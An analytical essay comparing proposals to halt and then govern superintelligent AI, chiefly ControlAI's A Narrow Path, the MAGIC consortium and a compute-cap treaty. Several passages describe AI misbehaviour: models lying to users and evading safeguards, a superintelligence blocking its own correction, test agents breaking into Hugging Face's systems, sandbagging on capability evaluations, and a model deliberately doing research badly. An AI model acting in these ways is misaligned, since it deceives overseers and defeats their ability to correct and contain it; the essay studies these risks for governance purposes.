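# Phased roadmaps for halting and then governing superintelligent AI

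## What the roadmaps propose and the terms they use

Since 2023, several research and advocacy groups have published plans to stop the development of superintelligent AI, build international institutions to keep it stopped, and only later allow it to resume under control. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. These roadmaps proceed in phases, each meant to create the conditions for the next.

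The advocacy group ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, as part of the *Superintelligence Campaign* it began in June 2024. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory, called MAGIC, that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long concerned with AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for legal limits on computation. The institute campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The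 most recent plan is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The plans drew wider attention in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, devoted part of his Hinton Lectures to the break-in, which he thinks unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice paused training of its newest models, and legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

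### Superintelligence, AGI and self-improvement

The plans and bills define superintelligence differently. Aguirre defines it as a system that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms even the combined expertise of many humans. Scher and colleagues begin with a similar comparison, but for the purposes of their treaty they define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban in the US Congress in September 2026 that, according to Common Dreams, covers any AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

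The second kind of definition is hard to apply because nobody can safely run the test. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft treaty by presuming that any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. The definition therefore states what the treaty is meant to prevent, but whether a developer has broken the treaty depends mostly on measurable limits on training and research.

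Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the term has no unified definition, and Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that would earn $100 billion in revenue. Aguirre uses "full" AGI to mean something much stronger than the everyday sense, a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do. He also reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining all three. A chess program is superhuman at only one task, and a chatbot that answers questions under supervision is general but not very autonomous, so neither can replace a person the way a system with all three properties could.

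AGI matters in the roadmaps mainly because of what might follow it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Aguirre describes it as the last and fastest in a series of feedback loops. In the slowest, success in AI attracts money for better chips and data centres over years. In the faster loops, researchers use AI to help develop new models over one or two years, and AI systems generate training data over months and write their own tools over days or weeks. In March 2025 he listed the last loop, in which systems improve themselves without people, as not yet possible. Christiano now expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research.

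Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research, substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. They therefore propose stopping development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate this research. After that point, limiting training would no longer be enough, because running such an AGI could produce better methods for building the next one. Governments would then have to police the use of AI as well as its creation.

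Since September 2026 the word has also had a quite different official meaning in the United States. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the executive order a week later. According to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, the new term covers whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it would seem to cover a service that recommends films. When Trump promised at the UN to "only encourage superintelligence", he was apparently talking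 about the whole AI industry, though Casar replied as if he had meant the technology his bill would ban. The order also calls for a proposed statutory definition, so the confusion may carry over into law. The roadmaps all use the word in the older sense.

### Why any builder would endanger everyone

The case for a worldwide halt starts from how developers make AI systems. They run a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system scores well on its tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell with certainty from the weights why a system made a particular choice, or set its goals by editing them. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what people want. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier versions of this problem: despite developers' efforts, current models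 exploit unintended shortcuts to a high score, lie to users, and can be talked out of their safeguards.

When a weak system fails in these ways, the developer can notice, change the training and try again. But a system far better than people at planning might be able to prevent the developer from correcting it, which would make the first serious failure permanent. Scher and colleagues think extinction could follow if the AI deliberately acted against people, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or if it pursued some other goal incompatible with human survival.

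If this is right, it doesn't matter who builds the system. A cautious democracy, a hostile state and a start-up would each have created something that none of them controls, and the consequences would cross borders. Aguirre makes the same point against governments that see AGI as a source of national power, arguing that the power would pass to the AI. Successful alignment would not reassure everyone else either. Scher and colleagues warn that an obedient superintelligence, built along current lines, might leave between one and ten people in command of the most powerful technology in existence.

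The likelihood of the catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they explain on its companion site, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that the title does not express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "you'll die" at a friend about to drink poison. Christiano puts the odds of a takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and says that no model or track record supports any such number. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

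They argue that the 10% risk is enough to justify a halt, because governments impose strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument depends less on the gloomiest forecasts, but it still assumes that nobody will learn to control such a system before somebody builds one. Scher and colleagues give reasons for this assumption without claiming to defend it fully. The misbehaviour of today's models is decent evidence that current training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that better methods will arrive too late.

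### Training computation and chips

To enforce a halt, governments need something they can measure, and most of the plans use the amount of computation in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in a little over two years. Aguirre calculates that if every person on Earth did one sum every five seconds without a break, a training run of roughly this size would take them around a billion years.

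Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for such counts. At that speed, one H100 would need roughly 640 years to do the calculations used to train GPT-4 and 16,000 years for Grok 4. Training Grok 4 in three months would take about 64,000 H100s, and more in practice because chips do not run at full speed. Plans often state the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, which measure how fast a group of chips can calculate. FLOP in this context counts the total operations performed.

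A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. MIRI's draft sets one at 10²⁴, a twentieth of the GPT-4 figure. Such a cap looks enforceable because the hardware is hard to hide. Tens of thousands of specialised chips fill buildings and draw a great deal of power, whereas people can copy an algorithm or a dataset and hide it on a drive. Hausenloy and colleagues add that cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, and that a limit on computation applies to many different designs of AI system. In 2023 they quoted an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. Only a handful of companies make the chips, so inspectors could start their count with those companies.

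This works only as long as computation remains a fair guide to capability, and there are two known problems. The first is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would permit steadily more capable systems. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap over time, and MIRI's draft also restricts research into better methods. The second problem is that some recent systems get better answers by doing more computation when used, which a limit on training does not restrict. Aguirre would cap this computation as well.

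### A stop, institutions, then development under control

The roadmaps differ but follow the same basic sequence. They begin with a halt, a binding stop to AI development beyond a stated limit. Next they propose institutions to make the halt last, chiefly bodies for verification, the means by which parties check that others comply. These institutions are meant to discourage defection, in which a party breaks or leaves the agreement to gain an advantage. Finally, development resumes under control, sometimes in a joint lab, an internationally run institution permitted to do work forbidden to everyone else. The halt's exit condition is what must be true before anyone may lift or relax it.

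*A Narrow Path* follows the pattern of halting and then governing most closely, with phases named Safety, Stability and Flourishing. The other proposals depart from it in different ways. MAGIC would open its laboratory when the moratorium begins, and expand its models only after showing that systems at existing capability levels are safe. Scher and colleagues put confidence-building and transparency measures before the full halt because they accept that the political will for a halt is lacking. Aguirre proposes caps now and leaves more powerful systems to a later decision by humanity as a whole. Plan A departs furthest from the pattern. Semafor describes it as a temporary US–Chinese pause in frontier research, but in the scenario AI and the economy keep advancing rapidly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

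Because the phases come in sequence, each one has to meet two requirements. It has to prevent superintelligence for as long as it lasts, without relying on institutions that only a later phase will create. It also has to produce whatever the next phase needs in order to start, such as a treaty, a working inspection system or a science of controlling AI. A national ban might fail the first requirement because it binds every laboratory in one country while a foreign competitor carries on. A treaty could keep everyone to the limit for decades and still fail the second, if it gave no one a reason to believe that going further had become safe.

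In the MAGIC proposal, the halt gives researchers time for the later work. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, pairs the laboratory with a global compute cap so that its researchers can study how to control powerful AI without being in a race.

The two can also conflict. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that concentrating safety research in one secure facility could slow it, because a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. But if the laboratory found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, which might well be safer to study, developers elsewhere could use the method to make the largest available models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

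## ControlAI's A Narrow Path

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a set of proposals for policymakers. The paper supposes that AI could cause human extinction and asks what response would deal with the danger for at least 20 years and lead to a stable international situation. ControlAI wrote that it had found no other plan that tried to cover the whole problem. It also wanted countries to agree on the response, because it saw dangers in one power imposing it on the others.

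Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, had co-written the MAGIC proposal the year before. He explained the new plan in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. ControlAI estimated that superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years. Miotti took the lower figure partly from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the upper one from a scenario in which making models larger stops improving them much and progress depends on better algorithms. He did not think the difference mattered much, because governments are so slow that even a deadline of five or ten years would be hard to meet, and because nobody knows how to control such a system.

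The introduction to *A Narrow Path* supports some of its premises poorly. In a comment under the plan's online announcement, one reader checked the introduction's factual claims and judged about half of them well supported. ControlAI supported the claim that AI can rival humanity by citing an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, and it gave no source for an estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader thought the first claim was probably true and the second could be. These gaps don't weaken the policies much, because the policies depend on the control problem being unsolved and would look much the same if superintelligence cost ten times as much.

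### What Phase 0 has to achieve

ControlAI calls the first phase of its plan Phase 0, or Safety. It consists of institutions, laws and policies that ControlAI says countries should adopt immediately. ControlAI thinks these measures should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years if governments implement them correctly.

Miotti described the 20-year figure as a "forcing function". Policy proposals often aim only to help somewhat, which makes it hard to tell whether they have succeeded. With a fixed period, the planners had to ask whether all the measures together would hold for that long. He said the period should be 20 years rather than five because governments need time to build institutions and scientists need time to lay the foundations of a new field. He thought both might finish sooner, but he wanted to leave room for delay.

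He also insisted that the plan would not stop AI development in general. He expected that, at the 2024 pace of progress, AI would automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, and would transform work and education within five to ten years, so people living under Phase 0 would still face enormous upheaval. His assurance that AI development would continue is only partly convincing, because ControlAI's conditions also restrict systems well short of superintelligence.

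Miotti considers computation the best available proxy for capability, but he told the Future of Life Institute that governments should not rely on it alone. He mentioned models that compute for longer when used, and the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which brought large gains from the same computation by showing how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. ControlAI therefore went beyond a single compute cap, which would have been the simplest policy, and added conditions on what AI systems may do and how developers may build them.

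### The four conditions

The most contested condition is that no AI may improve other AIs. ControlAI wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself recursively and too fast for people to follow, and to keep the feedback loops in AI development slow enough for people to supervise. It also worries that someone could use AI to research ways around the other limits. To enforce the condition, its policy bars AI systems from playing a major role in research or development that improves AI. The policy would prohibit a language model from training itself by adjusting its own parameters, but would allow a coding assistant to correct typos or write trivial functions.

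ControlAI limits this ban to what it calls "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. Some limit is necessary because every training run uses ordinary software to improve a model, so a ban on any program that improves an AI might outlaw all machine learning.

Another condition bars any AI that is able to break out of its environment, meaning the machines and permissions its developer intends it to use. A regulator who orders a shutdown needs to know where the system is running, so a system that could escape would weaken most of the other rules. Because the condition applies to what a system is able to do, a developer could not satisfy it just by pointing out that the system had never tried to escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July 2026 would clearly have failed to meet this condition,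 and inspectors who looked at models only before their public release would have arrived too late.

ControlAI also wants no "unbounded" AIs. A system is bounded if people can predict its abilities and behaviour. Under the plan, a developer may deploy a system only after making a valid safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of nuclear plants and aircraft make similar arguments, but they understand their machines much better than AI developers understand theirs. Miotti noted that AI developers can tell roughly how much a model will improve overall if they use ten times the computation, but not at what point it will program as well as a given human or become able to persuade people of things.

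This might be manageable for a narrow system. A company that makes software for reading X-rays could cite the system's limited training and limited access to other machines. For a general-purpose assistant connected to the internet, it's hard to see what a convincing safety case would look like today. Regulators would have to accept weaker evidence or refuse to permit most of the leading models.

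The remaining condition limits the general intelligence of AI systems so that none can reach a superhuman level at general tasks, though a chess program could still beat every human player. ControlAI would enforce this limit by requiring licences for models above certain sizes, based largely on the computation used in training.

National regulators would apply all these rules. ControlAI wants them to be adequately independent of political decision-making, which would be difficult to arrange in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. National regulators could shut down a training run or an entire project, permanently revoke a company's licence, remove the team responsible and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve the company and auction its assets.

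### One training run under the rules

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose assistant on rented chips, in a run large enough to need a licence. The cloud provider must establish who its customer is and tell the regulator, much as banks must identify their account holders. The company then applies for its licence, and the regulator must judge whether the finished model might be superhuman at general tasks. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the best evidence available is how much computation the company plans to use.

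While preparing the run, the company's engineers use a coding assistant to correct a few typos in the training script, which is legal. Then an engineer asks it to write a function that searches through hyperparameters, the settings that control training. Cody Rushing, an AI safety researcher who criticised the plan soon after its publication, thinks this counts as a trivial function. An inspector might disagree, because the purpose of the search is to produce a better model. If the company had an AI system invent and test changes to the training method, it would clearly violate the rules, and the regulator could stop the run.

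Suppose the company doesn't go that far and finishes training. It still may not release the model until it has made its safety case and satisfied the regulator that the model can't break out. Suppose the company then tests the model's ability to break into other computers, and the model does badly. This is reassuring only if the model was doing its best. Deliberately underperforming on tests is known as sandbagging, and it is one of the problems raised in *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), an entry in a competition that the research group Apart Research held to find weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. A company could also sandbag by testing its model in a way that hides what it can do.

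If a model behaves dangerously after the regulator has approved it, the regulator can call on the developer or the cloud provider for an emergency shutdown. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that either company would hesitate, since switching off a popular product is expensive. The commenter suggested giving the regulator direct control of the switch and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly. ControlAI's plan includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into the chips, and the commenter suspected that these would eventually be used for shutdowns. Until most data centres had them, a shutdown would depend on the companies that would lose money from it.

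Another weakness of the licensing threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A model as capable as Grok 4 would then take about 2×10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of what GPT-4 used, and a rival company might train it without needing a licence. One commenter called this the plan's primary weakness, because regulators who watch large data centres cannot easily block better algorithms.

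The ban on AIs improving AIs is part of ControlAI's answer. If people have to do most of the research themselves, algorithms should improve more slowly and the threshold should last longer. It would still need revising within 20 years, since human researchers made a great deal of algorithmic progress before AI systems could help them much. But the conditions partly depend on one another, so a critic who wants to drop the ban on self-improvement and keep the licences has to explain how the licences would keep up with faster algorithmic progress.

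### Phase 1: making the measures last

Phase 1, Stability, assumes that Phase 0 has worked and that nobody has built superintelligence. The remaining danger is that the restrictions collapse because countries or companies compete, or because a state or private group defies them and develops the technology. To prevent this, ControlAI proposes international institutions that together form a lasting system of AI oversight.

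*A Narrow Path* proposes GUARD, a joint research body that would work on alignment for all the member countries. One commenter described the paper's core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with more attention to international stability and a ban on competitors. The commenter suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. Doing so might make GUARD more productive and win over the industry, but it would also give the only permitted laboratory a commercial reason to build larger models quickly, the pressure the plan is supposed to remove.

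Miotti said that the international system can be stable only if it benefits everyone who takes part. Countries might value a share in joint research, or assurance that their rivals faced the same restrictions. But these benefits have to be available early, because Phase 0 already relies on an international agreement as well as national laws. A ban meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence has to apply in every country. A reviewer of *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* singled out the lack of incentives to join the treaty system that ControlAI set out in Phase 0. The plan mainly waits until Phase 1 to deal with the danger that a government might defect, so a country might have to accept the burdens of the halt years before it saw the institutions that were supposed to make staying in worthwhile.

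ControlAI could close this gap without changing the rest of the plan. Governments could negotiate the benefits of membership together with the prohibitions and set up GUARD at the start. Miotti seems to have had some overlap in mind. When he explained the 20 years, he included the new international institutions and the scientific foundations among the things that governments and scientists could complete in that time. On this reading, the Phase 0 prohibitions stay in force during the work of the later phases.

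The interviewer also asked about people who would call such a system authoritarian because it controls what everyone on Earth can build. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear bomb in their back garden or make biological weapons, and that few people regard this as tyranny. He admitted there is a trade-off between security and the free spread of technology, but thought a world where anyone could build superintelligence would be too unstable to survive.

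The comparison is a good answer to the charge that global prohibitions are illegitimate in themselves, but it is less helpful for judging how much control this one would take. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce, so inspectors can concentrate on them. Large clusters of chips are similar, but algorithms are not, and ControlAI's rules extend to how programmers at AI companies use their coding assistants. The nuclear powers also kept their own weapons when they agreed to limit everyone else's, whereas ControlAI's plan would require both the United States and China to give up superintelligence themselves.

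### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

ControlAI assumes that by the start of Phase 2, Flourishing, governments will have prevented rogue superintelligence and a stable international system will be in place. Researchers can then work on the scientific foundations of what ControlAI calls transformative AI under human control. Miotti said explicitly that this does not mean superintelligence. He wants AI to be a tool for economic growth and scientific progress, not a successor species. *A Narrow Path* therefore has a more modest goal than the phrase "controlled development" might suggest.

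Much of Phase 2 concerns metrology, the science of measurement. Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and treats it as a physical phenomenon like any other. People have a rough sense that a rock has almost no intelligence, a flower can respond a little to its surroundings, and a mouse can do far more. But nobody can place an AI system on such a scale or say how many mice or humans it is equivalent to. Miotti compares this to the study of heat before thermometers. Scientists experimented and drew up scales until they could measure temperature, which let them make precise predictions. He hopes for a theory that would let developers predict what a system will and won't be able to do before they build it.

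Intelligence may not turn out to resemble temperature. A thermometer gives a single number that means the same thing in any room, whereas an AI system can be superhuman at one task and fail at a closely related one. Scientists might end up with many separate measures and no general scale. Those measures could still be useful to a regulator, who mostly needs to know whether a model has particular dangerous abilities.

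The other main part of Phase 2 is safe-by-design engineering, in which a system's safety follows from how engineers build it. Miotti contrasted this with developers' current use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. He compared that method to giving an animal you don't understand a sweet when it does something nice and hitting it with a stick when it doesn't. The animal may learn to behave well in front of its trainer, but the trainer learns little about what goes on inside it or what it will do elsewhere. He added that even the AI companies don't expect the method to work for superintelligence.

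Regulators in Phase 0 have to decide whether a system is bounded and whether its general intelligence is below the limit, but the science for making such judgements is supposed to come from Phase 2. Until then, they would have to use crude proxies such as training computation. They could allow for the uncertainty by setting the limits well below the point where they expect danger, but then they would forbid many harmless systems. Higher limits would forbid fewer of these, but would also reduce confidence that the halt would hold for 20 years. ControlAI can reasonably answer that governments have to act before the science is ready, because it estimates that superintelligence might come first. That is a good argument for accepting crude limits, but the early restrictions would still forbid more harmless systems than a description of Phase 0 as a ban on superintelligence suggests.

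### The dispute over AIs that improve AIs

Rushing accepted the bans on systems that can break out and on unbounded systems, and thought a limit on general intelligence might be reasonable too. He objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs, which he considered extreme enough to make policymakers take the whole plan less seriously.

He thought the ban added little protection. One of its purposes is to stop companies from accidentally creating a dangerous system during an intelligence explosion, but researchers disagree about how likely such an explosion is. Its other purpose is to slow down malicious developers, and he believed other measures would do this better. AI companies would also strongly oppose the ban, because they exist to do research and it would interfere with that so directly.

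Rushing also doubted that anyone could draw the line between a major and a minor contribution. Many programmers ask an assistant for a new function and then edit the result. They could have written it themselves, only much more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save for its help to count as major. Rushing predicted that any boundary would be either too restrictive for companies to accept or too weak to matter. He preferred a simpler plan with a lower "safety tax", the added burden on developers of working safely. The plan would be built around control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them.

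ControlAI's best reply is its definition of found systems. One of the plan's writers said under the announcement of *A Narrow Path* that this definition would limit the ban to a very small subset of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone. The critic answered that the rule would still be onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems run on weights that developers found by optimisation.

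The critic is right about this. The plan needs the definition to keep ordinary software out of the ban, but the definition doesn't protect a programmer who uses an AI coding assistant, because the assistant is itself a found system. Whether the programmer has broken the law still depends on what "major" means.

By late 2026, AI systems were doing far more AI research than when Rushing wrote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

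Independent evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. AI systems can apparently do much of the work of research before their conclusions can be trusted.

These developments make Rushing's complaint about cost much stronger. In October 2024, the ban would have forbidden a practice that leading companies were only beginning to adopt. Two years later, it could force Anthropic to go back to writing most of its code by hand. His complaint about vagueness is now weaker in the most important cases. Some cases involving a single function will always be unclear, but a system that writes four-fifths of a company's code plays a major role in its research by almost any definition.

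The danger ControlAI wanted to prevent has also become less speculative. Nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion will follow from AI systems doing more of the research, and it might not if people are still needed to choose the questions and judge the answers. But ControlAI was worried about feedback loops that tighten until people can't supervise them, and the loop at Anthropic has tightened quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face also makes it harder to rely on control evaluations alone, because it happened while OpenAI was running a test.

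The legal scholar Peter Salib gives a different reason for doubt. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), he argues that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume, because an AI capable of building a more powerful successor would have much the same reasons to fear it as humans have to fear superintelligence. If he is right, one route to an intelligence explosion is less likely. In that case, he thinks regulators should focus more on the other risks from AI, which would favour Rushing's order of priorities.

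However, Salib is writing about what an AI would want, while ControlAI's ban also covers research that people tell an AI to do. Companies already assign this work to their models. A reluctant model might slow the research by refusing or doing the work badly, but a company would probably train the reluctance away. There would still be research for the ban to prevent even if no AI ever chose to improve itself.

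ControlAI might do better to ban AI systems from leading AI research but let them write code under human direction. This rule would give up some protection, because faster coding also speeds up research, and inspectors would have to judge who was really directing a project. But it would target the part of the work where human supervision is most at risk. Adopting it at the beginning of 2026 would also have required little change. By Anthropic's figures, it would have affected less than 1% of the company's research and development in February and about a quarter by August.

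## The Multinational AGI Consortium

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would belong to its member countries, which would forbid anyone outside the consortium to train a model above a set amount of computation. Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, also published a draft treaty for the ban and, in *Taking control*, recommendations for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

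Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a single laboratory because they thought auditing a finished model would be too late. A system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so overseers would have to watch the run itself and be ready to abort it. This doesn't quite establish the need for a monopoly, since inspectors could sit in several companies' data centres, and ControlAI later proposed giving national regulators the power to stop a training run. A better reason for a monopoly is that several companies would still race one another, even under close inspection.

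### The four characteristics

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. To make it exclusive, member countries would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check that other members did the same. Because companies might respond by buying their own chips, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In some versions of the plan, outside researchers could still use MAGIC's computers remotely, with MAGIC monitoring their activity.

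Hausenloy and colleagues expected the ban to leave most AI development alone, including narrow AI such as software for medical imaging or fraud detection. They thought people could largely control models below the limit because those models acted under supervision. But the limit is based only on computation, so it would allow a small model to run as an autonomous agent while banning a very large model that only predicts the weather.

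MAGIC's safety work would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4. Its researchers would try to reach the same capability with designs that people can understand and whose limits they can predict. If they proved these designs safe, they would slowly build more capable ones; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate approach was "cognitive emulation", an attempt to keep a system's abilities predictable by making it reason in human-like steps. Conjecture was working on this approach, so Miotti was not a neutral judge of it.

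Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs. They argue from first principles that human-level minds need not cause extinction, because humans exist and no single human has caused it. This makes a safe human-level system conceivable, but it is little help in building one or in judging a system far more capable than any person. They also expect safer designs to lose to ordinary ones trained with more computation, so they want to ban competing systems.

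The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth, with its computers cut off from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and would not be allowed to take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

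Hausenloy and colleagues argue that large projects can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from 1942 to 1946. The example is a poor one because the project hid its work from the public but not from its main future rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would allow more varied research but give spies more places to target.

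The United States and China might start the consortium with a small group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A discovery costs almost nothing to copy, so MAGIC could give it to every member without reducing anyone's share. Later, if the research went well, general-purpose systems might do a large share of the world's paid work. Members would then have to divide profits, and Hausenloy and colleagues say only that the division should be equitable.

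To limit leaks, Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the moratorium but only a few selected scientists to do the most advanced research. They would choose these scientists for expertise, security and freedom from conflicts of interest, while trying to represent many countries. A government might therefore give up its own advanced AI without having any of its citizens on the project. Hausenloy and colleagues think the economic benefits and greater safety would still make joining worthwhile. That may be true of a country with no prospect of building advanced AI, but China would presumably want its own scientists on the project.

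### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems above a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk estimates. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they used, which might cover a developer who found a much more efficient method.

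By the usual way of counting, a single H100 running at full speed would reach the Danger Threshold in under 12 days. It would take 32 years to reach the Moratorium Threshold, though 130 H100s could do it in about three months. The ban would therefore affect fairly few developers, but the regulated tier would include many university groups and small companies.

Miotti's treaty goes well beyond the MAGIC proposal's limit on new training runs, because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold as well as developing them. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much computation to train, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it from service. The treaty also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of their training with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that most of its operations didn't count.

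Miotti expected both thresholds to fall over time as algorithms improved. The treaty requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium limit, but it has no formula for lowering the limit and no automatic reduction if the parties disagree. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, the parties would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ within about six years to keep forbidding the same capabilities. An automatic yearly cut, which the parties could vote to suspend, would be harder for one reluctant country to block.

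The parties would also have to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would check compliance, study how to control powerful AI and take over adjusting the thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

A duty to negotiate is much weaker than a duty to set up the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members since 1970 to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Until the agency existed, countries would report their own "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a term Miotti does not define. They would also have to negotiate a procedure for independent inspections.

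The treaty would come into force 60 days after any two countries had ratified it. This would let willing governments begin quickly, but those two countries might have no advanced AI companies to restrain. A country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

### The consortium, the cap and the off switch

*Taking control* combines MAGIC and the compute cap with a demand that developers prove their systems safe. Miotti wrote it partly to oppose responsible scaling policies, in which companies voluntarily promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when they find them. He objected that these policies force auditors to prove a model dangerous, whereas in other hazardous industries the company must prove its product safe. He also pointed out that the policies let a company break its promises if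 it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk.

Under his alternative, a company working between the two thresholds would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. It might show that it understood how its model reached conclusions, that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti says these are only illustrations, and that AI experts do not know how to show that a system meets this standard of safety. If regulators applied the requirement literally, they would block nearly as much development in the regulated tier as in the prohibited one.

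MAGIC would also run an emergency shutdown system, which Miotti calls a "kill switch". Officials would monitor developers, raise an alarm if the risk became too high, and order companies to stop a training run or withdraw a model from the public. They would practise regularly. In one suggested drill, a government imagines that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and works with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes.

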